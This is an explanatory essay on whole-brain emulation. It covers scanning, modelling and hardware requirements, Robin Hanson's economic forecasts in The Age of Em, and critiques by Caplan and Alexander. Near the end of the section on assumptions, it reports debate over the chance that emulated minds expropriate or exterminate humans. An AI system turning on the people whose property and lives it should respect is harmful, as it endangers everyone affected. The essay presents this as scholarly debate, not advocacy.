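# Whole-brain emulation: what can be foreseen of the transition, and what would shape the society that follows

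## What whole-brain emulation is and what would have to exist first

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the workings of a particular human brain into a computer. Engineers would record the brain's structure in fine detail, build a program from the recording and run it. If the program were faithful enough, it would behave as that person would. Sandberg and Bostrom drew up the first detailed roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a workshop in Oxford, and later researchers still use their definitions. "Emulation" can also mean a single running copy, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em" and earlier writers called an "upload".

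No one has emulated a human brain. Work so far has been on small animals, mainly a roundworm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, and on pieces of mouse and human brain about a cubic millimetre in size (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*).

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation by whether the model reproduces the brain's inner workings as well as its outputs. The brain can be treated as a system whose state x changes by a rule f that depends on its inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose behaviour is an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F also matches f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the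 outputs agree because the inner workings do.

Brains plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which case no emulation could match its original moment by moment, because small differences in their starting states would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a less strict test, that the model's error be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that passes would behave in a way the original might have.

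Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or admit to having none.

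Size doesn't turn a simulation into an emulation either. Researchers have run models approaching the human brain in scale on large computing clusters, but these used simplified neurons to test whether the hardware could cope and didn't reproduce any particular person's brain. The best-known project of this general kind is Blue Brain, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade, had related goals. Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original aims proved harder than expected, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025).

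Emulation also differs from artificial intelligence designed from scratch because it takes its design from the brain. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared it with "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new machine without rewriting it. A programmer can port a program without understanding how it works, provided she understands the language it is written in. In a brain, the equivalent of that language is how small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, change state when signals reach them. If an emulation copies every unit, its state and its connections, it should have the original's intelligence, memories and habits, even if no one can explain how that intelligence works. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this approach "barefaced plagiarism" of nature in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted on a reader's blog, *highlighted passages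 from bostroms* (2016).

If people port a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, they cannot redesign it. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) therefore assumes a society of emulations that remain recognisably human, apart from a limited set of tweaks. But the porting comparison makes emulation sound easier than it is. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation needs some understanding of function, both to recognise which data matter and to test whether the result works. The condition "provided she understands the language" is also demanding, because neuroscientists understand only part of the brain's language.

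How good the copy has to be depends on what people want from it. Sandberg and Bostrom list success criteria that range from showing generic human behaviour, to resembling a particular individual more than anyone else, to filling a human social role such as a job. They add two philosophical criteria: whether the emulation is conscious, and whether it is a continuation of the original person. Forecasts about wages or institutions mostly depend on whether emulations can do jobs. They can be made without knowing whether emulations are conscious, although the laws people write for emulations may well depend on what they believe about consciousness.

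### Scanning, modelling and hardware

Three technologies have to exist before the first human emulation can run.

Scanning records a brain's structure and whatever else the model needs. The established method destroys the tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, so participants in the Oxford workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Microscopes already reach that resolution, but it is hard to image a whole human brain this way without losing slices. From the images, researchers can build a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. But electron microscopy captures little of the chemistry that affects how strongly a cell responds, such as which receptors are at a synapse or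 which ion channels are in the cell's membrane.

Modelling turns the scan into a program that runs. Software traces each cell through the slices, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types. Every cell and connection then needs an equation with numerical values, many of which the wiring map doesn't provide, as work on the fruit fly shows. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain, taking the wiring and the number of contacts between cells from a connectome. They inferred the strength of each connection from the number of contacts, and used another program's prediction of which chemical each synapse releases. They gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, because no one can measure these cell by cell. Experimenters used living flies to test the model's predictions about feeding, and some held while others failed, according to *Можно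 ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that in March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, building on the same model, claimed to have put a complete fly brain emulation into a virtual body. Calling it an emulation is generous, because so many of the numbers are assumptions.

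Hardware is the computing power and memory on which the emulation runs. Zanichelli and colleagues find that, for mammal-sized brains, memory and the speed at which processors can exchange data are now tighter limits than raw processing speed. How much of each a human brain emulation would need depends heavily on how detailed the model must be.

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, translation and simulation, while Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording activity in living brains as equal in importance to mapping structure. Wiring alone doesn't reveal how a neuron behaves, so modellers need recordings to set their models' parameters and check the results. This is a problem for emulating humans, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure predicts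 function in worms, fish and flies, then applying that knowledge to the scan of a larger brain. Whether what holds in a fly will also hold in a human is an open modelling question.

An emulation would also need a body, real or virtual. Hanson expected that an upload with no connection to the world would go mad or attempt suicide. He thought crude eyes and fingers might be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics, but most other trades would have to wait for better robots or virtual reality. The body also affects the model's accuracy, because hormones and other signals from it alter what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that simulating the brain and some parts of the body will be enough. They propose testing a simulated body by connecting a real animal's nervous system to it and seeing whether the animal is fooled.

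These three technologies can advance in parallel. Sandberg and Bostrom found few cases in which one capability must be complete before work on the next can begin, so the engineering alone doesn't determine which technology will arrive last.

### Levels of detail

A brain model could represent whole regions, single cells or the molecules inside them, and the level of detail it needs determines what a scanner must record and how large a computer must be. Sandberg and Bostrom use an eleven-level scale of detail, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Each of levels 5 to 9 adds detail to the level before it.

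| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Abstract information processing, or whole brain regions as connected modules |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrical state of the cell membrane: ion channels, currents, voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7–9 | Proteins, gene expression and the arrangement of protein complexes in the cell |
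| 10–11 | Single molecules, then quantum interactions |

Models lower in the table need more computing power but less understanding of the brain. At the bottom, the computing power required may be prohibitive. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, whereas a model at level 1 or 2 requires someone to have worked out what each part of the brain computes, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

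Whole-brain emulation depends on scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour is insensitive to its small-scale details. Computers have this property, so an engineer can predict what one will do from its logic operations and ignore the individual electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting the large eddies requires simulating the small ones too. If the brain has scale separation at some level between atoms and behaviour, emulation at that level can work. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible otherwise.

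An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two thought the first emulations might have to go down to levels 8 or 9. The physicist Richard Jones argues that only a molecular simulation would work and that the project is therefore infeasible, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book. Eighteen years after the workshop, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary biological detail as unresolved. The details that they say might be needed include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, and the peptides that adjust how whole circuits respond.

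The question has stayed open because only experiment can answer it. Researchers have to build a model at a given level of detail and compare it with the animal it came from, which takes a wiring map and activity recordings from the same individual. Such paired data are exceptionally rare. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with only 302. A poor match is also hard to interpret, since the level of detail may be too coarse or the values used in the model may be wrong.

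The first emulation may well need more detail than later ones, because its builders won't know what they can safely leave out. They may copy more than necessary and simplify afterwards. In that case, the cost of an emulation could drop soon after the first success, even if computers don't get cheaper.

### What can be foreseen and what makes a difference

Assuming the three technologies arrive, the transition is the period from the first working human emulation until emulations do most of the economy's work. The settled society is what exists afterwards, once institutions have adjusted. We can ask how far anyone can predict the order of the technologies, the resources they will take and the conditions at the start, and which of those details would determine the kind of society that results. These questions need separate answers because the details that are easiest to predict may not be the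 ones that matter most.

An emulation is a stored program, so anyone with the file and a spare machine can run another copy. Hanson attributed the technology's most dramatic effects, including the fall in wages he forecast, to this ease of copying.

Given current methods, it is about as foreseeable that the first scans will destroy the brain, but this probably matters much less. It will put off many volunteers, but a single scan can supply any number of copies, so a shortage of volunteers would slow the transition more than it would change the outcome.

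It is hard to foresee which technology will arrive last, and the answer could matter a great deal. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, reasons that if hardware comes last, emulated animals will give plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may surprise a public that had stopped paying attention. If scanning comes last, a large population of emulations may be copied from a few scanned people, called templates. These differences would plainly affect the transition, but it is much less clear whether they would last into the settled society.

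Electron, X-ray and expansion microscopy (which swells the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve it) are all candidates for scanning the brain, and picking the winner now would be guesswork. The choice would matter to few people in the settled society unless it changed which of the required technologies arrived last. Sandberg's model includes only the tools' capabilities, not the type of microscope.

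The dispute over early conditions is largely about path dependence. A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on early events and not only on the underlying conditions. For example, the first ten people scanned might supply most of the workforce a generation later. The process is path dependent if they hold that position because they were first, but not if employers would have ended up choosing the same ten from any pool of candidates. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which a state has become too costly or impossible to leave.

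Claims about such a future also vary in strength. A conditional forecast is a claim about what would follow if a named assumption held, such as "if emulations are cheap and anyone may copy them, wages will fall". A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, meant to help people prepare rather than to predict what will happen. *The Age of Em* falls between the two. Hanson assumes cheap emulations and asks what standard economics and other sciences imply. He calls the result a self-consistent scenario, and he chose some of its values because they seem most likely and others because they keep the analysis simple. A reader who disputes one of his conclusions has to work out which kind of choice it depends on.

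### The main texts

The discussion rests on a few works. In a 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson asked what would follow if uploads came before human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap dealt with the engineering. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated emulation as one of several routes to minds that greatly exceed human ones, and pointed out that the order in which the technologies arrive affects how much warning people get. Hanson expanded his essay into a detailed picture of an economy of emulations in a 2016 book. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 revisited the roadmap in light of seventeen more years of neuroscience.

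Both technical surveys deliberately leave out society. The Oxford workshop avoided socioeconomic questions, and Zanichelli and colleagues exclude ethical and social ones. Hanson takes the technology as given and concentrates on its consequences. How the way the technology arrives would shape the society that follows has been studied far less than either the technology or its consequences.

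## The view that the settled society can be foreseen whatever the route

Since 1994 Robin Hanson has argued that the society emulations would produce is easier to foresee than the years leading up to it. In his first essay on the subject, he wrote that most visions of the distant future are unclear because so many other changes will happen first. He thought uploading was an exception, and compared it to a dawn with sharp implications "regardless of the night that went before". He developed the argument in a 2012 talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference series on advanced technology, and then in *The Age of Em*, which he expanded for a 2018 paperback. He was still giving talks under the book's title in 2026.

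In a competitive market, the price of a good tends towards the cost of making it, whatever sellers charged at first. Hanson thinks that once people can copy workers, wages will likewise tend towards the cost of adding a worker. Anyone who can add a worker for less than that worker earns has a reason to do so, no matter who built the first emulation or how. He thinks the route matters to those who live through it (he argued in 1994 that delay would make the transition more sudden and more unequal), but he expects the settled society to have much the same main features whichever route is taken.

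### Hanson's method

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described applying standard economics to emulations as a conservative approach. He assumed competitive markets with little regulation because economists' predictions are most reliable for such markets, and because anyone proposing a regulation needs to know what would happen without it. He wasn't predicting that governments would regulate emulations lightly.

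He also assumed that, in the period he describes, people can copy an emulation or change its speed but can't extract its musical ability, combine parts of two minds or merge two copies that have had different experiences. The tweaks he allows in the book are a small exception. In a mailing-list message, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) defended this assumption by comparing the brain to tangled old financial software that survives only as object code, which machines run, without the source code that programmers read. He argued that it would be very hard to extract a clean general-purpose version of such software, even with dozens of examples to study. Another member of the list objected that emulations won't be much like today's software.

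He also narrows the subject by describing the settled society and leaving the transition aside, and by assuming that employers still want human minds. He makes that assumption because he expects software written from scratch to lag behind brains for a long time at the things brains do best, as he argued on his blog Overcoming Bias.

Hanson doesn't claim much certainty for the resulting picture. In *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis should usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent without that condition. Hanson said on David Gardner's podcast *Rule Breaker Investing* (transcript published by Fox Business) that the future is important enough to deserve a hundred books on scenarios that each have a 1 per cent chance.

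In the 2012 talk he sorted his conclusions by how much he had to assume to reach them. For some, he assumed only an economy much larger and richer than today's, which centuries of ordinary growth would also produce. Such an economy would have better technology, bigger organisations, more specialised jobs, more genres of art, and a wider gap between the largest and smallest of most things.

Other conclusions depend on there being workers that factories can build and anyone can copy. Such workers could last indefinitely if someone paid for their upkeep, and they could be sent over a communication line as data. An employer would train one and copy it a million times. Hanson includes both the fall in wages and very fast growth among these conclusions, so any machine that could replace people in most jobs would have these effects, whether or not it was an emulation.

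Hanson's other conclusions depend on the workers having human minds. Emulations would remember being human, fall in love, argue and gossip. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams at once, so that friends and lovers stay together, and to run managers faster than the people they manage. In a firm of 341 people where every boss has four subordinates, the top three ranks contain 21 people. One mind running 21 times faster could do all 21 jobs and would spend far less time in meetings. Most of the vivid detail in *The Age of Em* comes from conclusions of this kind, which also rest on the most assumptions.

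### How copying brings wages down

Hanson's 1994 example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. She has no strong feelings about whether the world should contain more people like her, and someone offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her spouse, her paintings and her job, and the copy would start without them. She might well agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could even borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

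As long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest income any of them will accept for a copy, another copy is worth making. Each copy makes contract lawyers less scarce, so clients pay less, and copying stops when the wage falls to that minimum. Most uploads could refuse to be copied without changing the outcome, because Hanson's argument requires only enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages up. High pay in other professions doesn't last either, since copies can borrow to train for those too.

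The size of the fall depends on how quickly extra workers become less valuable. In a footnote to the essay, Hanson suggests a standard model in which output is a product of powers of labour and capital. With illustrative exponents, it is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, L is the number of workers, A is the level of technology and K is capital, here meaning machines and buildings other than the computers that run emulations. A competitive employer pays a worker what one more worker would add to output, which is

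w = 0.6 × A × (K/L)^0.4

Suppose that capital is fixed, the wage starts at $100,000 a year, and an emulation costs $20,000 a year to run, including hardware, energy and cooling. The first copy brings in $80,000 a year more than it costs, so people make more copies. For the wage to fall to $20,000, a fifth of its starting value, the number of workers has to rise by a factor of 5^(1/0.4), or about 56. Output then rises by a factor of 56^0.6, or about 11.

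Each worker now produces a fifth as much as before, but the economy as a whole is far richer. In this model, owners of capital always receive 40 per cent of output, so their income also rises about elevenfold. For someone who earned $100,000 from work and owned an average worker's share of the capital, income from that capital would rise from about $67,000 a year to about $745,000. Someone with the same starting wage who owned no capital would have to live on $20,000, and only if employers were still willing to hire humans. Hanson therefore advised readers in 1994 to diversify their assets away from wages. He also argued that a tax on uploads and copies, with the proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose, could leave almost everyone better off.

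In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks are available, nearly all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and utilities needed to run an emulation. In the example, where that cost is $20,000 a year, wages could be as high as $80,000. If the cost were $1,000, they could be at most $4,000. On this forecast, wages would collapse only if computing became very cheap compared with human labour.

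A shortage of computers would also change who gains. If factories couldn't build them fast enough, the rent on each one would rise until it absorbed most of what an emulation earned. Wages would still be close to the running cost, but only because the rent had raised that cost. The gains would go to the computers' owners, and human workers would keep much of their pay until supply caught up.

### Growth when factories can make workers

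The example kept capital fixed, but a richer economy would build more of it. Wages depend on the ratio of capital to workers, so once the wage has settled at the running cost, every new machine creates work for more emulations. Growth then doesn't slow as capital accumulates, because doubling capital and workers together doubles output. Today, doubling capital alone would raise output by only about 32 per cent in this model (2^0.4 is about 1.32), because there aren't enough people to use the extra machines.

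Suppose capital is worth three years' output today, its owners reinvest everything they earn and nothing wears out. At a wage of $20,000, each unit of capital would produce about 11 times as much as it does now, and the economy would double in a little under six months. If the running cost fell to about $6,400, the economy would double every month. So the simple model reaches Hanson's growth rates without absurd numbers, but it does so by assuming that people can turn output into any kind of capital without delay.

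Hanson estimates the rate in two other ways. The first is based on how long machinery takes to reproduce itself. Machine shops and factories now take about one to three months to make as much machinery as they contain, according to a passage of the book that Alexander quotes. Some 3D printers can print half of their own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. The second extrapolates from history. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster again, so Hanson assumes another jump of similar size and gets a doubling time of between a week and a month.

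The historical estimate depends heavily on which past jump in growth rate one assumes will repeat. In the 2012 talk, Hanson said that the farming economy doubled about every 1,000 years and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of about twelve weeks, so a shorter figure must come from the earlier jump or from different estimates of past growth. Hanson calls this method a weak clue. For the rest of the book he uses a doubling time of one month, and he expects the whole era to last only a year or two of calendar time.

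Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in his 2016 review on Econlib. He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning laws, natural resources, locations and any crucial task that emulations did badly and humans had to do at human speed. He wrote that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. He argued that obstacles may have delayed those changes but people eventually overcame them, and that the first city or nation to overcome the obstacles to using emulations might dominate the world.

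Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that overcoming some bottlenecks isn't enough, because doubling the economy every month requires overcoming them at an accelerating rate. He thought one-in-a-million odds of monthly doubling would be generous even if emulations arrived.

Much of this dispute is about whether plentiful inputs can make up for a scarce one. Suppose land and permits account for a tenth of production and their supply is fixed. If the model treats them like the other inputs, doubling everything else still raises output by 87 per cent, so growth slows only gradually. But if no one may pour concrete without a permit, doubling the number of builders adds no output. Hanson's factory estimate is based on how fast machines can make machines, and leaves out planning permission and most of the rest of Caplan's list. His historical estimate includes every bottleneck that past economies met,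 but it rests on only two jumps. Caplan bases his figure of one in a million on a strong presumption against extraordinary claims and a guess that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him, not on a model.

Hanson has also described the growth rate as more conditional than the book's headline figure. When an audience member asked in 2012 whether such growth would tear society apart, he replied that people's ability to handle change limits how fast growth can be. He was assuming that emulations would find ways to adapt, and would otherwise have to predict a lower rate. The claim that growth would speed up is therefore much better supported than any particular doubling time.

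In a comment on Caplan's review, a reader named Bill Woolsey asked what all these emulations would produce, and why. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and buildings.

The wage forecast does not depend on growth this fast, since wages fell in the example with capital fixed. Caplan rejects the growth rate, but he agreed with Hanson on Econlib that few ordinary humans could earn wages in competition with emulations.

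### Selection for people who will work for little

Few people today would volunteer for long hours at subsistence pay, but Hanson argues that the workforce doesn't have to represent people today. As wages fall, those who dislike the terms stop making copies, and those who accept them continue. Before long, without anyone having changed their mind, most emulations are copies of a few capable people who will work for the least and who find life worth living even when it is hard. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, who are the most likely to repay their loans.

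In 1994 Hanson described this as the return of Darwinian evolution. He thought human values should eventually evolve to favour the fastest sustainable growth in numbers, but that the world now changes too quickly for human generations to keep up. He therefore saw Europe's declining populations as a temporary aberration. Copying an emulation takes almost no time and passes on values far more reliably than raising children does, so evolution could catch up. On his university web page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he says he has recently worked on the worldwide fall in fertility, which he attributes to cultural drift.

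Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a line of copies the highest long-run return, including any leisure that earns back its cost through better work, so emulations wouldn't be as poor as possible. Those reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind, as would those who made copies for pleasure and ran out of money. Selection should also change attitudes to death. Suppose a copy has a small chance of great success and will otherwise go broke and lose its hardware. Emulations who see that loss as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much will make the copy, and so will leave more copies than those who see it as dying and refuse.

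In the book Hanson goes much further, and expects emulations to be about as elite as heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, and to be more often married and religious than people are now. These details are less secure than the basic selection argument, because they depend on the assumption that traits that go with productivity among today's workers will also mark out a tiny group chosen from billions.

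Caplan accepts selection but uses it to argue against the rest of the book. He asks why employers who can choose from everyone alive wouldn't copy humble workaholics who have no personal life and serve without complaint. If they did, we could learn little about emulations from how ordinary humans behave. Hanson replied that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. He added that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots.

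Caplan and Hanson also disagree about coercion. Caplan thinks owners would motivate emulations with pain and the threat of death, and gives the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. Hanson pointed to research suggesting that pain helps only with routine physical work. Caplan answered that the workers in that research were free to quit. In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. That is a good reason to expect the first volunteers to bargain, but their consent wouldn't by itself restrain whoever later held their files.

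Hanson didn't think docility mattered to most of the book, so he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan did, and concluded that Hanson was about 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson recounted and found 19 clear judgements, 12 of them against him, which made him 63 per cent wrong in Caplan's view. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's view that emulations would be robot-like, and without those the figure was 31 per cent. Percentages from two opponents judging five pages are a poor measure of accuracy, but half of the disagreements came from a single premise about what kind of person gets copied.

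### Would the minds stay sealed?

Alexander liked the book and accepted most of its central analysis, but he doubted that people would leave the emulated minds unaltered for long. Brain research today is slow because experiments can injure or kill the subject. With emulations, researchers could run a controlled trial on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong from a backup. Alexander expected employers to suppress sexual desire almost immediately, then apply the equivalent of a stimulant only to the part of the brain that needs it, and finally take control of workers' reward centres. He feared an economy in which firms trade endlessly with one another and no one is left who wants anything for its own sake, an idea he took from the writer Nick Land.

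In *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replied that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. Mind-wandering helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities. Love and sex help people form and maintain relationships, and workers who neglect relationships often lose out to those who keep them up. The brain's features evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects employers to repair and repurpose them more often than remove them.

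This is persuasive about crude changes, since a worker on permanent stimulants would probably be a worse worker, but less so about changes that researchers have refined over many trials. Hanson made a similar point to Alexander's in 1994, writing that crude modification, combined with rerunning experiments from identical starting points, might make values evolve even faster. The assumption also has to hold for a long time as the emulations experience it. Hanson's typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed, so an era of one or two calendar years would give researchers one or two thousand subjective years to study minds that they can copy at will. Minds might well be hard to modify at first, but it is hard to believe they would remain so throughout that period.

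### Which conclusions depend on which assumptions

If either competition or the sealing of minds failed, only some of Hanson's conclusions would go with it.

| Conclusion | Open competition | Sealed minds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained workers can travel as data, and very fast minds must be close together to converse | Not needed | Not needed |
| Wages fall towards the running cost | Needed | Not needed |
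| The economy doubles in weeks or months | Needed, and bottlenecks must give way | Not needed |
| Most workers accept long hours and the ending of copies | Needed | Not needed, though editing could speed it up |
| Workers keep human friendships, religion and leisure | Affects which habits survive | Needed |

The conclusions in the first row follow mostly from physics. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, so two people anywhere on Earth can share a virtual room without noticing the delay. To do the same, by Hanson's figures, emulations running at 16 times human speed would have to be within about 1,000 kilometres of each other, those at 256 times within about 60 kilometres, and those at 16 million times within a metre. No law or market could change these limits, although people would still decide how fast to run emulations and where to put them.

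Wages could fall further if engineers could edit minds, because an emulation stripped down to the parts a job required would be cheaper to run. Such editing could also make the society less human, and most of the book's chapters on love, religion and status might then no longer apply.

The forecast that ordinary humans will live comfortably on their investments isn't in the table because it depends on emulations continuing to respect human property, which neither assumption guarantees. Hanson hopes they will, for the same reasons that workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings. Caplan pointed out that many generations of emulations would pass in one human year, so even a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriation in each generation adds up to about 40 per cent a year. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope and few guarantees. In a comment on Econlib (2016), after a public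 debate with Caplan on the subject, he said he had meant to put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year at no more than 30 per cent.

The assumption of open competition supports the most conclusions, but it is also the one that governments could most directly overturn. Alexander warns against trusting it too far. Hanson cites the engineer John Watkins as a successful forecaster for his 1900 predictions about life a century later, but Alexander judged only 8 of the 28 even somewhat correct. One failed prediction was that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. Alexander blames the failures on Watkins's expectation that people would converge on whatever is most efficient, and he finds the same expectation in Hanson.

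Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but he thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage. In the worked example, if a treaty held the number of workers to ten times today's level, the wage would settle at about $40,000, twice the running cost. Every illegal copy would earn its owner about $20,000 a year above expenses, and any country outside the treaty could take the business. This is a strong reason to expect cheating, but it doesn't show that enforcement must fail. Inspectors could watch a few enormous computing centres much more easily than millions of cheap machines, and the amount of computing power the first emulations need depends on the route.

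## The view that the order of the technologies shapes the society

The last of scanning, modelling and hardware to mature sets the date of the first emulation, and the other two keep improving in the meantime. In his 2014 forecasting model, Sandberg similarly assumed that emulation arrives, at the earliest, when there is enough computing power, a project that can afford it and a machine that can scan a whole brain. People who think the order matters argue that the improvements made in the meantime change the world in which the first emulation appears. If hardware was ready decades before the other two, a single project might be able to run a million emulations in its first week.

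Hanson has described the arrival of emulation in more than one way. In the 1994 essay, he assumed that computers as powerful as a brain would already exist when neuroscientists worked out how its cells behave, which helps to explain why he expected emulation to arrive suddenly. *Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson 2008) described a race in which the first emulation may be very expensive and its makers may need months or years to build a market for it. He returned to the order of the technologies in a later blog post, *Bad Emulation Advance*. As its title suggests, progress towards emulation can be bad news if it comes at the wrong point in that order.

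### If hardware comes last

Suppose scientists can already scan and model a brain, and lack only a computer large enough to run a human one. They would be able to emulate smaller brains first. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a person. If the computing power needed is proportional to the number of neurons, and the price of that power halves every two years, a project could afford to emulate a mouse about 20 years before a human. Human emulation would then surprise few people.

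The first human emulations would also be slow and costly. In *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008), a reply to Hanson, the economist James Miller wrote that a group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers, at off-peak times, for the thousand hours it might take to prove that an emulation worked. If prices halve every two years, renting ten times as much hardware as the group could buy brings the demonstration forward by nearly seven years. Miller guessed that the first emulation might run at a tenth of human speed, so it would have about a hundred hours of experience in that time. No employer would want an emulation at that price, but everyone would know that cheaper ones were coming.

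How long they would have to wait is less certain. If the first emulation needs $1 billion of hardware that lasts five years, it costs $200 million a year, ignoring electricity and interest. To compete with a lawyer who earns $100,000, its cost has to fall by a factor of 2,000, which takes 11 halvings, or 22 years at one halving every two years. But Hanson expected engineers to cut costs by several orders of magnitude fairly easily once they began trimming surplus detail from the first model. If they cut costs by a factor of 1,000, only one more halving would be needed, and the wait would be two years plus however long the cost-cutting took.

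Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, doubted that anyone could save that much without understanding the brain well enough to upgrade it. If he was right, either there will be more warning than Hanson's figures imply, or *The Age of Em* is wrong to assume that the minds will stay sealed.

Advance warning doesn't guarantee a calm transition. Miller suspected that once cheap emulations were obviously on the way, governments would spend trillions on crash programmes. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone slow down to make the technology safe, but each might press on for fear of the other. The hardware would be so expensive that the first emulations would belong to states and very large firms, which would have had years to prepare, whether by writing laws or by racing to be first.

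### If modelling comes last

Now suppose the scanners and computers are ready but the models don't work. Neuroscientists would have a complete map of a human brain but couldn't simulate it until somebody found what the models were missing.

A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explained that such a breakthrough could be abrupt, even though most technology improves smoothly, because emulation would in effect copy a finished design. The participant compared it to breaking into a locked room where an advanced civilisation had left its nanotechnology. People could improve their lock-picking tools for years without gaining any nanotechnology, then open the door and have all of it. Bostrom's point about warning also matters most when the technologies arrive in this order, because outsiders can follow the price of computers much more easily than they can judge how close neuroscientists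 are to a working model.

Computers would keep getting cheaper while the models failed. When an emulation first worked, there would be a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power than the first emulation needs. Suppose again that the first feasible emulation would need hardware costing $1 billion. If a working model arrives t years after that hardware exists, and the price of computing halves every h years, $1 billion will by then run 2^(t/h) emulations.

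| Price of computing halves every | Modelling 20 years late | Modelling 40 years late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | about 1,000 emulations, $1 million each | about 1 million, $1,000 each |
| 4 years | 32, about $31 million each | about 1,000, $1 million each |
| 8 years | 5 or 6, about $180 million each | 32, about $31 million each |

The overhang depends heavily on how fast prices fall. Doubling the halving time from two years to four cuts the number of emulations after 40 years from a million to a thousand. If prices stopped falling, waiting would not increase what $1 billion could buy, although the world might still build more computers in the meantime.

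An owner could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Hardware that runs 1,000 emulations at human speed might instead run one of them a thousand times faster, if it could move data quickly enough. Hanson's easy efficiency gains would apply here too. If engineers cut the computation the model needs by a factor of 1,000 in its first year, the same hardware could run a million emulations instead of a thousand.

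The size of the overhang is probably limited, because hardware can partly make up for ignorance. Miller noted that the better the hardware, the less good the software has to be. Modellers who don't know which details of a cell matter could use cheap computing to include all of them, which would bring the breakthrough forward. Cheap computing wouldn't help if they lacked a measurement that nobody could take.

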